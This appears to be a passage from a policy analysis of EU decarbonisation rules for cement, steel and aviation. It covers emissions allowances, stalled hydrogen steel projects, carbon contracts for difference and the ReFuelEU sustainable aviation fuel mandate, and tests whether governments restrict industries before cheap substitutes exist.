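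The EU capped emissions from cement and steel in 2005, when neither industry had a cheap substitute for its main process. This refutes the simplest version of the claim, that governments don't restrict industries without cheap substitutes. But free allowances kept the rule weak, and EU industry still counted as loosely restricted in 2023.

The phase-out law is a harder case for the claim. At €80 an allowance, the clinker plant's average price would pass the strict-restriction threshold of €60 a tonne in 2032 under the law and in 2033 under the Commission's proposal. The proposal would therefore delay strict restriction by only about a year, although it would delay the end of free allowances by four years.

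Legislators in 2023 could have expected clean steel to become affordable eventually, since the Energy Transitions Commission put its extra cost at about $60 per tonne of CO2 avoided, less than the price of an allowance that year. They had less reason to expect this of cement, for which the same organisation's forecast works out at more than $160 per tonne of CO2 if making a tonne of cement releases 0.6 tonnes of CO2. On that forecast, they were agreeing to charge cement makers the full carbon price even though no cheap substitute was expected.

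But they have yet to impose that price. The plant pays an average of less than €12 per tonne of CO2 in 2026, and the Commission proposed a delay before the first steep cut in free allowances took effect, partly because carbon capture infrastructure was late. This is what the account predicts for rules in sectors without cheap substitutes. If Parliament and the Council keep postponing the steep cuts, cement will support the claim. If cement makers are paying for most of their emissions by 2033 and capture is still expensive, cement will be one of the clearest counterexamples.

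The reason legislators agreed to phase out free allowances fits poorly with an explanation based on cheap substitutes. They adopted the phase-out together with the border charge, which makes imports more expensive but does not make clean cement cheaper to produce. With imports more expensive, EU producers can pass on more of their carbon costs, much as power companies could when they lost their free allowances in 2013.

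## Green steel: cancelled projects and attempts to create demand

If EU law stays as it is, steelmakers will pay for all their emissions by 2034, so they need a cleaner way to make iron before then. In the early 2020s several European companies chose hydrogen. By late 2026, ArcelorMittal had cancelled its German hydrogen projects, Thyssenkrupp had put off using hydrogen until 2031, and the Swedish company Stegra lacked the money to finish its plant.

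### How hydrogen replaces coal

Stegra, formerly H2 Green Steel, is building a plant in Boden, in northern Sweden, that will make hydrogen, iron and steel on one site. Electrolysers will use electricity to make hydrogen from water. Hot hydrogen will then strip the oxygen from iron ore, leaving solid, porous iron called direct reduced iron, which an electric arc furnace will melt to make steel. According to the European Investment Bank's project summary, *H2 GREEN STEEL*, the process should avoid about 90 percent or more of the emissions of a coal-based plant.

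The chemistry sets a minimum for the amount of hydrogen:

Fe₂O₃ + 3H₂ → 2Fe + 3H₂O

A tonne of iron therefore needs at least 54 kilograms of hydrogen. In 2024 Thyssenkrupp, Germany's largest steelmaker, sought 143,000 tonnes of hydrogen a year for a plant that will make 2.5 million tonnes of iron, according to *Thyssenkrupp Steel продолжает строительство установки прямого восстановления железа в Дуйсбурге* (2026) in the Russian trade journal Металлургический бюллетень. That is 57 kilograms per tonne of iron, close to the minimum.

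An electrolyser uses roughly 50 kilowatt-hours of electricity to make a kilogram of hydrogen, so the hydrogen for a tonne of iron takes about 2.85 megawatt-hours. This electricity costs €114 at €40 per megawatt-hour and €228 at €80. The steelmaker also has to pay for electrolysers, storage and pipelines. If hydrogen costs €5 per kilogram in total, the hydrogen for a tonne of iron costs €285, nearly half the price of a tonne of finished steel at €600.

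Direct reduction plants can run on natural gas instead of hydrogen, which cuts emissions by more than half compared with a blast furnace. If a tonne of iron needs 3 megawatt-hours of gas at €30 each, which release 0.6 tonnes of CO2, the gas costs €90. Switching to hydrogen at €5 per kilogram would then add €195, or €325 per tonne of CO2 avoided. With allowances at €80, hydrogen would have to cost less than about €2.40 per kilogram to compete with gas, and even with allowances at €200, less than about €3.70.

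### What buyers would have to pay

The Fastmarkets forecast put the current cost gap between green and conventional steel in Europe at 41 percent. If conventional steel costs €600 a tonne, the premium is €246, about twice what the Energy Transitions Commission expected in 2018, though inflation explains part of the difference. If making a tonne of conventional steel releases 2 tonnes of CO2 and making a tonne of green steel releases 0.2, the abatement cost is €246 ÷ 1.8, or about €137 per tonne of CO2.

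A steelmaker that had to buy every allowance at €80 would pay €160 in allowances per tonne of conventional steel and €16 per tonne of green steel. The €144 difference would offset more than half of the green steel premium, leaving €102. As long as steelmakers receive most of their allowances free, conventional steel stays cheap and the carbon price covers much less of the premium.

As with cement, the final customer would barely notice the premium, which is less than 1 percent of the price of a €30,000 car containing a tonne of steel. But a carmaker that can buy the same steel elsewhere for €600 has little reason to pay more unless its customers or the law require it.

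### Where the projects stand

| Project | Plan | Outside support | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcelorMittal, Bremen and Eisenhüttenstadt | Up to 3.5 million tonnes of steel a year | €1.3 billion, which the company gave up | Cancelled in June 2025 |
| Thyssenkrupp, Duisburg | 2.5 million tonnes of iron a year | Up to €2 billion of about €3 billion | Under construction, start moved from 2027 to 2029 |
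| Salzgitter, Lower Saxony | Electrolyser, direct reduction plant and arc furnace | €1.3 billion, against total costs of €2.5 billion | Opening planned for 2027 |
| Stegra, Boden | 2.5 million tonnes of steel a year | Loans from Swedish state lenders and the EIB | About 65 percent built, at least $2 billion short |
| ArcelorMittal, Dunkirk | Arc furnace for 2 million tonnes of steel a year | Half of €1.3 billion | Site preparation, start planned for 2029 |

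ArcelorMittal had planned to start its German plants on natural gas and gradually switch to hydrogen. Argus Media's *ArcelorMittal halts DRI-EAF projects in the EU* (2025) reports that the company was unable to make a final investment decision in November 2024. Its contract with the German government required construction to begin by June 2025, according to Biofuels Digest's *ArcelorMittal Europe cancels green hydrogen conversion plans in Germany*, so it had to decide. In a statement quoted by DW, the company said green hydrogen was not yet viable and iron made with natural gas was not competitive. A construction grant cannot solve that problem, because the plant would still lose money on each tonne it made. In October 2026 the Eisenhüttenstadt works still depended on its blast furnace, and SteelOrbis' *ArcelorMittal Eisenhüttenstadt restarts BF, long-term future remains uncertain* described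 the plant's future production route as unresolved.

Thyssenkrupp kept building its direct reduction plant in Duisburg but now plans to buy less hydrogen and to start later. Its new tender seeks 20,000 to 40,000 tonnes a year from 2031, as SteelOrbis' *Thyssenkrupp Steel launches new hydrogen supply tender for Duisburg direct reduction plant* reports. That is 14 to 28 percent of what it sought in 2024 for delivery from 2028. The plant will run on natural gas until 2031, and the company has set no date for running it entirely on hydrogen.

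Thyssenkrupp attributes the plant's two-year delay mainly to engineering, while the European Commission blames construction delays linked to the project's novelty, the German news agency dpa-AFX reports in *Thyssenkrupp Steel*. Cheaper hydrogen would not have prevented these problems. The plant will replace only one of Duisburg's four blast furnaces, according to SteelOrbis' *Thyssenkrupp delays Duisburg DRI plant start-up to 2029*.

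The delay probably makes Salzgitter the first company to produce green steel in Germany, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Grüner Stahl* (2026). It is doubtful that this first steel will be green, because Salzgitter also plans to begin with natural gas. Bloomberg's *Germany Raises Green Steel Aid for Salzgitter to €1.3 Billion* (2026) describes the company as one of the few German steelmakers still committed to switching to green steel.

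Stegra has come closest to building a large plant that uses hydrogen from the start. In June 2026 it completed a €1.4 billion financing round, led by Wallenberg Investments, that was supposed to pay for the rest of the plant, but by September a review had found that finishing it would cost much more. SteelOrbis' *Stegra needs at least $2 billion in additional financing* attributes the increase mainly to inflation and the cost of speeding up construction after a long slowdown.

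Later reports put the shortfall higher. Omni's *Exledamot om Stegra*, a Swedish news report, cites sources who say the company needs about 30 billion kronor. That is twice the June round and more than a third of the roughly €8 billion it had already raised, according to Head Topics' *Stahl*. Anders Oscarsson, a former board member, says something undoubtedly went wrong in the cost calculations. Stegra's investors and lenders hoped to find the money by mid-December.

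These are failures of construction and finance, so they are weak evidence of whether hydrogen steel could make a profit at Boden. They do show why the first plants are expensive. A company building a new kind of plant learns many of its costs only during construction, and every month of delay adds interest and wages.

### What went ahead

ArcelorMittal confirmed its Dunkirk furnace in February 2026, eight months after cancelling the German plans. The furnace will melt a mix of scrap, direct reduced iron and liquid iron from blast furnaces, and should emit 0.6 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, about a third as much as the blast furnace route. By October the company had committed €300 million to site work and equipment, according to SteelOrbis' *ArcelorMittal advances Dunkirk EAF and Mardyck electrical steel projects*. ArcelorMittal (2026) attributed its confidence to EU plans to limit steel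 imports, reform of the carbon border charge, and a long-term electricity contract with the French utility EDF. Energy efficiency certificates, a French scheme to promote energy savings, will pay for half of the project.

On projected figures, Dunkirk is also a cheaper way for a government to cut emissions than Thyssenkrupp's plant. The Dunkirk furnace should avoid about 2.4 million tonnes of CO2 a year. Over twenty years, €650 million of support comes to about €14 per tonne avoided. Thyssenkrupp's plant could avoid 3.5 million tonnes a year on hydrogen, which would put the aid at €29 per tonne over the same period if the state paid the full €2 billion. If it ran on gas throughout and avoided half as much, the aid would be about €57 per tonne.

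The comparison makes Dunkirk look better than it should, because its furnace needs scrap that other mills could have melted. If Dunkirk outbids another mill for scrap and that mill turns to coal-based iron, total emissions fall by much less than 2.4 million tonnes. The advantage of hydrogen-based iron is that it adds to the supply of clean iron.

Electric furnaces are not economic everywhere either. ArcelorMittal plans to stop making steel at its Duisburg-Ruhrort site from October 2027, subject to approval by its supervisory board, which would affect around 550 jobs. Thyssenkrupp supplies the site with liquid iron under a contract that expires at the end of September 2027. ArcelorMittal announced in December 2024 that it was ending the contract, citing rising carbon costs. SteelOrbis' *ArcelorMittal to end steel production in Duisburg in October 2027* reports that the company examined an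 electric furnace and found it uneconomic. Carbon costs are already affecting decisions, though at this site they have led to a planned closure instead of a cleaner plant.

In the United States, Hyundai Steel still plans to open a $6 billion mill in Louisiana in late 2029. It would begin with natural gas and carbon capture, and use green hydrogen later. Hydrogen Fuel News' *Hydrogen Production Powers Hyundai Steel's $6B Low-Carbon Louisiana Mill* (2025), an enthusiastic trade article, quotes a Louisiana energy researcher who says green hydrogen costs three to four times as much as hydrogen from fossil fuels. Hyundai's plan therefore depends on gas at first, as Thyssenkrupp's and Salzgitter's do.

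Cement makers face a different technical choice, because hydrogen cannot eliminate the CO2 that limestone releases. In July 2026 thyssenkrupp, whose businesses include cement technology, announced the inauguration of an oxyfuel plant at Mergelstetten in southern Germany. An oxyfuel kiln burns its fuel in oxygen instead of air, so its exhaust is mostly CO2 and steam, which makes the CO2 easier to capture. The method doesn't need expensive hydrogen, but cement makers still have to transport and store the CO2. The inauguration shows that engineers can build such a plant, but not whether cement made this way can be profitable.

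### What the setbacks changed in policy

The clearest effect was on the terms of subsidies. In 2023 the EU approved German aid for Thyssenkrupp, made up of a €550 million grant and conditional payments of up to €1.45 billion, according to the European Commission's *State aid* (2023). Thyssenkrupp presented the funding as a way to bring about "an early end to the use of natural gas". When cheap hydrogen did not become available, the company negotiated at length to keep the money without the obligation. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronext in August 2026, the Commission approved the change and Thyssenkrupp's shares rose as much as 7.5 percent that day, though analysts also cited better profit forecasts.

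The revised terms let the company raise its use of hydrogen as supply, cost and customer demand allow. SteelOrbis' *Thyssenkrupp Steel secures revised tkH2Steel funding terms for flexible hydrogen transition* reports that Thyssenkrupp considered the revisions necessary because of the slow hydrogen market. The market's failure thus led directly to looser policy. The governments had to choose between paying for a plant that would cut emissions by about half and risking no new plant, as had happened with ArcelorMittal. Their decision was defensible, but it showed other companies that conditions on aid may be negotiable once construction has begun.

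The setbacks are a weaker explanation for the EU's import limits. The proposed quotas would put extra duties on steel imports above a set amount. The EU had limited steel imports under temporary safeguards since 2018, and these were due to expire in 2026, so it had to decide on a replacement regardless of what happened to hydrogen. ArcelorMittal did say its confidence in Dunkirk depended on the import limits, which gave governments a climate argument for them. But a quota protects European blast furnaces as much as electric furnaces, and does not by itself make clean steel more competitive within the EU.

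The evidence on carbon rules is mixed. The border charge took effect on schedule in January 2026, after ArcelorMittal's cancellation. The 2023 reform had already required the Commission to review the trading system in 2026, so failed projects did not prompt the review. They may, however, have contributed to the slower phase-out of free allowances that the Commission proposed in July 2026. Besides energy prices and foreign competition, the Commission cited the weak business case for clean industrial projects, and the cancelled steel projects are examples of that weakness.

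Bataille and colleagues report that recent political developments in the United States have reduced or ended most federal support for industrial decarbonisation, clean energy tax credits and clean procurement. They contrast this with China, which announced a dedicated fund for industrial decarbonisation in October 2025. The American cuts followed a change of government, so they are poor evidence that failed plants led the government to withdraw support.

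### Paying the gap in the carbon price

Demand-pull policies guarantee buyers or prices for a clean product before it can compete. Wagner and Rabley report that fewer than one in ten announced clean hydrogen or carbon capture projects have reached a final investment decision, which they link to weak demand and fragmented policy.

A carbon contract for difference guarantees a company a fixed price for each tonne of CO2 it avoids. The company and the government agree on this "strike price", usually for several years:

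annual payment = (strike price − allowance price) × tonnes of CO2 avoided

With the costs in the earlier example, a plant that makes a million tonnes of green steel a year avoids 1.8 million tonnes of CO2 and needs a strike price of about €137 per tonne of CO2. With allowances at €80, the government pays roughly €102 million a year. If allowances rise to €120, it pays €30 million. At €200, the company would pay the government about €114 million under a two-way contract. The formula assumes that the company gains the allowance price on every tonne it avoids, either by selling spare allowances or by charging more for steel because its competitors pay for their emissions.

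These contracts give governments a financial reason to keep carbon prices high. Each €10 fall in the allowance price would cost the government in this example another €18 million a year. A finance ministry with many such contracts would have to consider that cost before supporting a weaker cap. This may be the strongest way a subsidy can prepare for restriction, because it makes weakening the restriction later expensive.

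But a fixed strike price does not protect the company from higher hydrogen prices. If hydrogen costs €1 more per kilogram, a tonne of iron costs €57 more, and the contract pays the same. The government can link the strike price to energy prices, but then it takes on a risk that could become very large. The conditional payments offered to Thyssenkrupp, worth up to €1.45 billion, were meant to support the use of hydrogen, but they did not make the planned amount available on time.

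### Public buyers and private buyers

Public procurement quotas require government bodies to buy a minimum share of clean material. A city that buys 10,000 tonnes of steel a year and must take a fifth of it from clean mills would pay about €490,000 more at a premium of €246 a tonne. The quota binds only the public buyer, so steelmakers can still sell conventional steel to everyone else. A later government can also cancel it quickly. The American clean procurement rules depended on executive orders and were reduced or cancelled, which shows how little a steelmaker can rely on such promises when planning a plant that will run for decades.

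Private companies can also create demand by forming buyers' coalitions. Google takes part in the Sustainable Steel Buyers Platform and agreed in September 2026 to take certificates for up to 91,000 tonnes of steel from Stegra's first year of production, according to SteelOrbis' *Google partners with Stegra to boost demand for lower-emission steel*. The certificates let Google claim the steel's environmental benefit even if another company uses it. This avoids the cost of shipping Swedish steel to American data centres, but it requires careful accounting so that two companies do not claim the same tonne.

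Google's purchase covers less than 4 percent of the plant's planned annual output. If Google paid the entire €246 premium, it would contribute about €22 million, or roughly 1 percent of the money Stegra still needs. Other buyers have signed contracts for Stegra's steel. *Stegra completes €1.4 billion financing for Boden green steel plant* (Kefeli 2026) lists the truckmaker Scania and the parts manufacturer Schaeffler among Stegra's shareholders. Stegra ran short of money despite these contracts, so demand was not its main obstacle.

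Hydnum Steel, a Spanish start-up, has gone further in finding customers. Kefeli (2026), in *Hydnum Steel secures €150 million funding commitment for Puertollano green steel project*, reports that the company has sold the full output of its first phase for five years. The project also has a €150 million commitment from a fund managed by the Spanish state development company COFIDES. But Hydnum planned to start construction only at the end of 2026, so it has not yet delivered any steel under these contracts. They are better evidence that customers are willing to buy green steel than that Hydnum can deliver it at the agreed price.

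### Standards, levies and two-sided auctions

A product standard bars steel or cement whose emissions per tonne exceed a limit. Bataille (2020), in *Heavy industry*, proposed starting with simple products and tightening the limit gradually, to remove the most polluting domestic and foreign supply until governments can adopt stronger carbon prices. He proposed combining the standard with public procurement, buyers' clubs and contracts for difference. A limit of 1.5 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel would exclude steel from a blast furnace that emits 1.8 tonnes and allow steel from the Dunkirk furnace, at 0.6.

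A single emissions limit has a serious weakness, because mills can meet it by melting scrap, without any new clean iron. They could send their scrap-based steel to countries that have the standard and their coal-based steel elsewhere. Regulators could reduce this by setting a stricter limit for steel with a higher scrap content, but they would need reliable emissions data for each product. In 2020, Bataille described this area as still in its infancy.

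Bataille and colleagues also suggest making a whole sector pay for its first clean plants. If 5 percent of steel were green and carried a premium of €246 a tonne, a levy of about €12 on every tonne sold would cover it and add 2 percent to the price of ordinary steel. They also recommend tradable production requirements like those that built up the market for electric vehicles. Each company would have to make a minimum share of clean product or buy credits from one that makes more. Both policies are restrictions, since they impose a cost on every producer. That cost is small while the clean share is small, and it rises as the share grows unless the premium falls.

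In a two-sided auction, a public intermediary buys a clean product from the producers asking the lowest prices and sells it to the customers offering the highest, and the government pays the difference. Producers can have long contracts, which help them borrow, while customers can sign short ones. Competition on both sides limits the subsidy. Germany set up H2Global to trade hydrogen products this way, and the EU's planned auction for synthetic jet fuel would work similarly.

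If the intermediary bought 30,000 tonnes of hydrogen a year, the middle of the range in Thyssenkrupp's tender, at €5 per kilogram and resold it to steelmakers at €2.40, it would lose €78 million a year. The hydrogen would make about 526,000 tonnes of iron and avoid 316,000 tonnes of CO2 compared with gas, so the subsidy would be about €247 per tonne avoided, on top of the €80 carbon price. Auctions can identify the cheapest supplier, but hydrogen will still be expensive if all suppliers have high costs.

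### Preparing for restriction or standing in for it

*Accelerating Industrial Decarbonisation* (Aliu, Berg and colleagues, 2025) argues that tax incentives should complement carbon pricing and infrastructure investment, never replace them. It is also useful to ask whether demand-pull policies complement restrictions or replace them. A subsidy prepares for restrictions if it lowers costs, creates companies that gain from strict rules, or commits the government to a later limit. It replaces restrictions if it pays companies to build cleaner plants while leaving the old ones free to pollute.

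In 2023 the EU passed a law to end free emissions allowances for steelmakers, before any large hydrogen steel plant was running. The usual advice is to legislate such penalties only after subsidies have produced a working substitute. Legislators hoped that subsidies would get clean plants built by the time the penalties became heavy, but delays have made that harder.

Stegra, whose product gains from a high carbon price, has urged the EU to preserve a strong emissions trading system, as the "green spiral" predicts. But Stegra has only one plant, which is unfinished, and the established steelmakers in Eurofer want free allowances phased out more slowly. Most of the companies that received large subsidies for cleaner steel also own blast furnaces. Thyssenkrupp will still run three in Duisburg after its new plant opens, so its interests will remain divided, unlike a wind turbine maker's.

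The subsidies have done more to prepare the industry for a limit on coal than for one that would require hydrogen. Steelmakers can choose gas-based iron or electric furnaces, and a full carbon price would make both more attractive than the blast furnace. On the figures used here, a gas-based plant would not buy hydrogen at €5 per kilogram even at an allowance price of €200. The EU could therefore finish phasing out free allowances and still have a steel industry that burns a lot of gas. To go further, it would need much cheaper hydrogen or a product standard that gas-based iron cannot meet.

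## Aviation: a fuel mandate ahead of affordable fuel

Airlines have no cheap halfway fuel, whereas steelmakers that cannot afford hydrogen can switch to natural gas and still cut their emissions by about half. In 2025, sustainable aviation fuel (SAF) made from waste oils cost about three times as much as ordinary jet fuel in Europe. Synthetic SAF, made from hydrogen and captured carbon dioxide, would have cost about twelve times as much. The EU had nevertheless passed a law in October 2023 that requires fuel suppliers to sell SAF from 2025 and synthetic SAF from 2030.

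Legislators knew the mandated fuel was expensive. When the law was adopted, the EU news site EUbusiness described it as a response to the fuel's low supply and to prices much higher than those of fossil fuels. The lack of a cheap substitute was therefore a reason to legislate, which makes aviation the clearest case so far against the claim that restrictions come only once one is available.

### Who has to comply

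The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2405* (2023), or ReFuelEU Aviation, puts the main duty on fuel suppliers, who must include a minimum share of SAF in the fuel they deliver to EU airports with more than 800,000 passengers or 100,000 tonnes of freight a year. Fuel from food crops, palm or soy generally does not count, so suppliers rely mostly on fuel made from waste.

Airlines must instead load, at each covered airport, at least 90 percent of the fuel that their departing flights need over a year. This stops them from filling up on cheaper fuel outside the EU and carrying it in. The rule applies to European and foreign airlines with at least 500 passenger flights a year from these airports.

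The European Parliament lists the required shares of sustainable aviation fuel (SAF) as 2 percent in 2025, 6 percent in 2030, 20 percent in 2035 and 70 percent in 2050. Part of this must be synthetic from 2030. BioEnergy Times, a trade site, reports that synthetic fuel must average 1.2 percent of all fuel over 2030 and 2031, with at least 0.7 percent in each year. It must reach 35 percent by 2050.

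National governments set the fines for suppliers that fall short, but the EU law sets a minimum:

minimum fine = 2 × (SAF price − jet fuel price) × missing tonnes

SAF Investor's *EASA publishes 2025 reference prices for ReFuelEU Aviation* reports the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) prices for this purpose. Jet fuel cost €640 a tonne in 2025 and biofuel €1,925, and EASA estimated that synthetic fuel would cost €7,520 to make. The minimum fine is therefore €2,570 for each missing tonne of biofuel and would be €13,760 for synthetic fuel. Suppliers also have to make up the missing tonnes the next year, so skipping a tonne of biofuel would add at least €3,855 to their costs, three times the extra cost of complying on time. As long as someone is selling SAF, suppliers under ReFuelEU have no reason to pay the fine and sell ordinary fuel, unlike the supplier in the earlier example,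 who faced a $500 penalty.

The UK has its own mandate, also with a separate quota for synthetic fuel, but suppliers that fall short can pay a fixed buy-out fee. The fee caps the cost of complying, because suppliers will pay it whenever the extra cost of SAF is higher. The EU's fine rises with the price gap, so it sets no such cap. The British design limits the extra cost to passengers if clean fuel stays expensive, while the EU's gives investors in new plants a stronger guarantee of demand.

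### What one passenger pays

A flight with 150 passengers might burn 4.5 tonnes of fuel, or 30 kilograms per passenger. At 2025 prices, that fuel costs about €19 per passenger without any SAF. If prices stay the same and suppliers pass on exactly what they pay, the mandate adds the following:

| Year | SAF share | Of which synthetic | Extra cost per tonne of fuel | Extra cost per passenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
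| 2025 | 2% | None required | €26 | €0.80 |
| 2030 | 6% | 1.2% | €144 | €4.30 |
| 2035 | 20% | 5% | €537 | €16 |
| 2050 | 70% | 35% | €2,858 | €86 |

In 2030, synthetic fuel makes up a fifth of the quota but more than half of the extra cost. The 2050 figure is probably too high, since companies should learn to make synthetic fuel more cheaply over 25 years.

Airlines say they already pay more than this. *Excessive SAF fees in the EU*, by IATA, the airlines' global trade association, reports that suppliers add an average fee of about $54 to each tonne of jet fuel, compared with about $30 based on EASA's prices. IATA lobbies for airlines and the $54 figure comes from its own survey, but even that fee would add only $1.62 per passenger to the example flight.

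Public support reduces the cost further. The European Commission's *Comunicación de la Comisión relativa a la publicación de los datos necesarios* (2026) explains the support for flights subject to the EU carbon price. An airline that replaces a tonne of jet fuel with biofuel saves about €232 in allowances. It can also receive free allowances worth €526, which leaves €527 of the €1,285 gap. For synthetic fuel, free allowances cover 95 percent of the gap that remains after the carbon price. But the EU has reserved only 20 million allowances for this support. Even if all of them went to synthetic fuel, they would support only about 209,000 tonnes, less than EU suppliers will need in 2030 alone.

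### The first year

Airlines had repeatedly warned that suppliers would miss the 2 percent target, according to Biofuels Digest's *European airlines likely beat 2% green jet fuel target last year* (2026). But suppliers delivered 1.1 million tonnes of SAF in 2025, or 2.8 percent of the fuel at EU airports, according to CAPA's *EASA reports SAF accounted for 2.8% of EU aviation fuel in 2025* (2026). In 2024, before the quota applied, they had delivered 193,000 tonnes. Such a sudden increase suggests that the mandate caused much of it, though the free allowances may explain why suppliers exceeded the required share.

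Biofuel was an expensive way to cut emissions. Based on EASA's price gap, 1.1 million tonnes of it cost about €1.4 billion more than the same amount of jet fuel. CAPA estimates that this avoided 3.77 million tonnes of CO2, while Dinheiro Vivo's *Fornecimento de combustível sustentável para aviação quase sextuplicou na UE em 2025* gives 3.33 million. Each tonne avoided therefore cost about €375 to €425, more than five times the average price of an EU allowance that year and well above the Energy Transitions Commission's 2018 forecast.

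About 80 percent of the SAF came from used cooking oil, most of it from outside Europe, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *L’approvisionnement en SAF de l’Europe a dépassé le mandat en 2025* (2026). This limits how far the mandate can lower prices, because the supply of waste oil depends on how much food people fry, not on demand for fuel. When SAF deliveries rose almost sixfold, the price gap narrowed only from €1,351 to €1,285 a tonne. Solar panels became cheap because factories could keep making more of them, but waste-oil fuel will probably not follow the same path.

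Synthetic fuel could follow it in principle, but few companies make any yet. The first European demonstration plant, in Frankfurt, can produce about 2,000 tonnes of SAF a year. At 2025 fuel volumes, the minimum for 2030 is about 275,000 tonnes, and the two-year average requires about 472,000 tonnes a year. Money.ro's *Aviația europeană schimbă combustibilul pentru a scăpa de dependența de petrol* reports that about 50 projects are awaiting final investment decisions and that no large plant has received one. In EASA's most optimistic scenario, Europe could make about 600,000 tonnes of synthetic fuel in 2030, but that depends on projects that investors have yet to approve.

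The biofuel part of the 2030 quota, about 1.9 million tonnes at 2025 volumes, looks achievable. EASA expects existing EU plants to produce about 1.5 million tonnes of SAF in 2030, or 3.7 million including plants that companies are building or have decided to build. EASA describes the EU as on track for 6 percent, but that is doubtful for the synthetic part.

### How many times the price of jet fuel?

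Estimates of how alternative fuel prices compare with jet fuel prices vary with the fuel, the date and the source. EASA's 2025 figures put biofuel at 3 times the price of jet fuel and synthetic fuel at nearly 12 times. CAPA's *Destination 2050 calls for stronger support for SAF allowances* reports that Airlines for Europe, a lobby group, says 3 to 10 times, which is no higher than EASA's figures. Suppliers may also count synthetic fuel made with nuclear power toward the mandate, which the Commission estimates costs about 9 times as much as jet fuel.

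The price of SAF can fall relative to jet fuel even as SAF becomes more expensive. S&P Global's *EU to stick to SAF mandates, resists industry calls for change* (2026) reports that the market price of SAF averaged 3 times that of jet fuel in 2025 but was only 1.7 times as high in April 2026. SAF had risen from $2,180 to $2,731 a tonne, but war in the Middle East had more than doubled the price of jet fuel. The gap in dollars, which determines the cost of the mandate, fell only from about $1,460 to $1,140 a tonne.

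The cost of synthetic fuel has moved further from what legislators expected. While the EU was drafting the law, estimates put it at 3 to 6 times the price of jet fuel. Between 2024 and 2025, EASA's estimate of the production cost fell by only about 2 percent, from €7,695 to €7,520 a tonne.

### Why such an expensive rule could pass

The cost of a mandate is the required share multiplied by the price gap, so legislators can require a very expensive fuel if they start with a small share. In 2025, the rule added about 4 percent to the cost of jet fuel, less than ordinary swings in the oil price. Passengers pay the extra cost, but they will probably never notice it on a ticket. The legal duty falls on fuel suppliers, which can pass the cost on to every airline at the same airport, so no airline is at much of a disadvantage to its competitors there.

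The large costs also come late. The required SAF share rises by four percentage points between 2025 and 2030 and by 14 in the next five years. Few of the legislators who voted in 2023 will have to defend the 2035 quota. They also left the steepest cuts in free allowances for steel and cement to their successors.

The evidence for this explanation is mainly the design of the law, since there is no clean comparison with a country whose mandate began at 20 percent and failed. But the arithmetic is persuasive, because a 20 percent share of the same biofuel would have immediately raised fuel costs by about 40 percent.

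Small early quotas can fail to build support for stricter ones. In the green spiral, early policy creates companies that later defend stricter rules. But the companies that gained most from the first year of ReFuelEU refine waste oil, and they have little reason to defend a synthetic fuel quota that their plants cannot fill. The synthetic fuel makers that would defend it have not built their plants yet.

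### Pressure to loosen the mandate

Patrick Pouyanné, the chief executive of the oil company TotalEnergies, predicted in January 2026 that the EU would have to reduce its SAF targets, just as it had retreated from its ban on combustion engines. In April, the Commission official Jo Dardenne said that the review due in 2027 would produce a report but no revision, according to S&P Global. Switzerland had adopted the EU rule in January, extending the mandate beyond the EU.

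The airlines' objections grew as 2030 approached. In November 2026, Jonathon Counsell, head of sustainability at IAG, which owns British Airways and Iberia, asked the EU for more realistic quotas. *IAG fordert realistischere SAF-Quoten von der EU* (Boese, 2026) reports his view that production of sustainable aviation fuel is about five years behind schedule and that the industry could face several billion euros in fines for not using fuel that isn't for sale.

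His figure is plausible. If suppliers delivered no synthetic fuel in 2030, the minimum fine would be about €3.8 billion at 2025 prices and volumes. But suppliers would owe the fine, and airlines would pay only what suppliers passed on, about €3 per passenger on the example flight. Counsell's stronger point is that fines won't get a plant built if it lacks finance. Germany, Luxembourg and Austria are preparing a pilot auction with over €2.1 billion for synthetic fuel. If that money had to cover the whole price gap, it would pay for about 305,000 tonnes, little more than the required minimum for one year.

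The UK faces a similar problem and is considering a similar retreat. A government consultation in November 2026 included options for more flexibility over the size of the synthetic quota and the cap on fuel made from waste oils and fats. The Aviation Environment Federation, a campaign group, opposes weakening the rules unless clearer evidence of a shortage emerges. Long (2026), in *Keep alternative-fuel standards high, AEF tells the Government*, argues that suppliers paying the buy-out fee would show the mandate is working, because passengers would then pay for the pollution. That is right if the aim is to charge for emissions, but less convincing as a way to get plants built unless the government spends the money on them.

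### Carbon prices for longer flights

The EU also charges airlines directly for their emissions. In 2008, it decided to include all flights to and from Europe in its emissions trading system, but in 2012 it limited the charge to flights within Europe after strong opposition from the United States and China. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, then created a global scheme called CORSIA, under which airlines buy offsets for emissions above a baseline instead of paying for every tonne.

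In July 2026, the Commission proposed to extend the EU charge from 2029 to flights leaving Europe for airports within 5,000 km of Frankfurt. Mondaq's *European Commission Proposes To Extend EU ETS To International Flights Beyond Europe* says this would cover Turkey, Saudi Arabia and the large hubs in the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, India, China or Japan. If a flight to Dubai burns 150 kilograms of fuel per passenger, an allowance price of €80 per tonne of CO2 would add about €38 per seat. SAF costs far more than that per tonne of CO2 avoided, so most airlines would pay the charge and keep burning jet fuel.

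The 5,000 km limit is a political compromise. Exame's *Nova regra da UE para aviação cobra emissões, mas evita confronto* (2026) cites officials who told the Financial Times that the Commission had first planned to cover every departing flight. The Commission's transport, industry and trade departments resisted, fearing retaliation and harm to European airlines. The campaign group Transport & Environment estimates that about 47 percent of European aviation emissions would stay outside the system. *UN rejects EU carbon pricing for flights to Middle East* (Lecca, 2026) reports that ICAO criticized even the narrower plan, saying it would undermine CORSIA.

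The cost of SAF cannot explain where the Commission drew this line, because a tonne costs the same whether the plane flies to Dubai or New York. The same package would also give steel and cement makers more free allowances while making airlines pay for more flights, although avoiding a tonne of CO2 with SAF costs more than capturing one at a cement plant, by most estimates. If the price of substitutes decided who pays, the Commission would have done the opposite. But the package is still a proposal, and airlines defeated a similar plan in 2012.

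### Is a rule that costs little a real exception?

ReFuelEU so far counts as only loosely restrictive under the scoring rule, with a score of 1 on both measures. The 2 percent quota costs about €8 per tonne of CO2 across all the fuel sold, and replacing 20 percent of the fuel by 2035 would cut emissions by less than 20 percent. Adding the carbon price on flights within Europe would make aviation partly restricted at most. The mandate therefore refutes the claim that governments never restrict a sector without a cheap substitute, but it does not yet refute the narrower claim that strict restrictions require one.

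The later steps are already law, though, and they change the result. At 2025 prices, the quota would cost about €46 per tonne of CO2 in 2030 and €170 in 2035, far above the threshold for a strict rule. A better theory is that governments tolerate a small total cost, however expensive the substitute is, and this fits the first year of ReFuelEU. But it gives up the original claim, because the price of the substitute would then affect how much clean fuel a government requires, not whether it acts at all.

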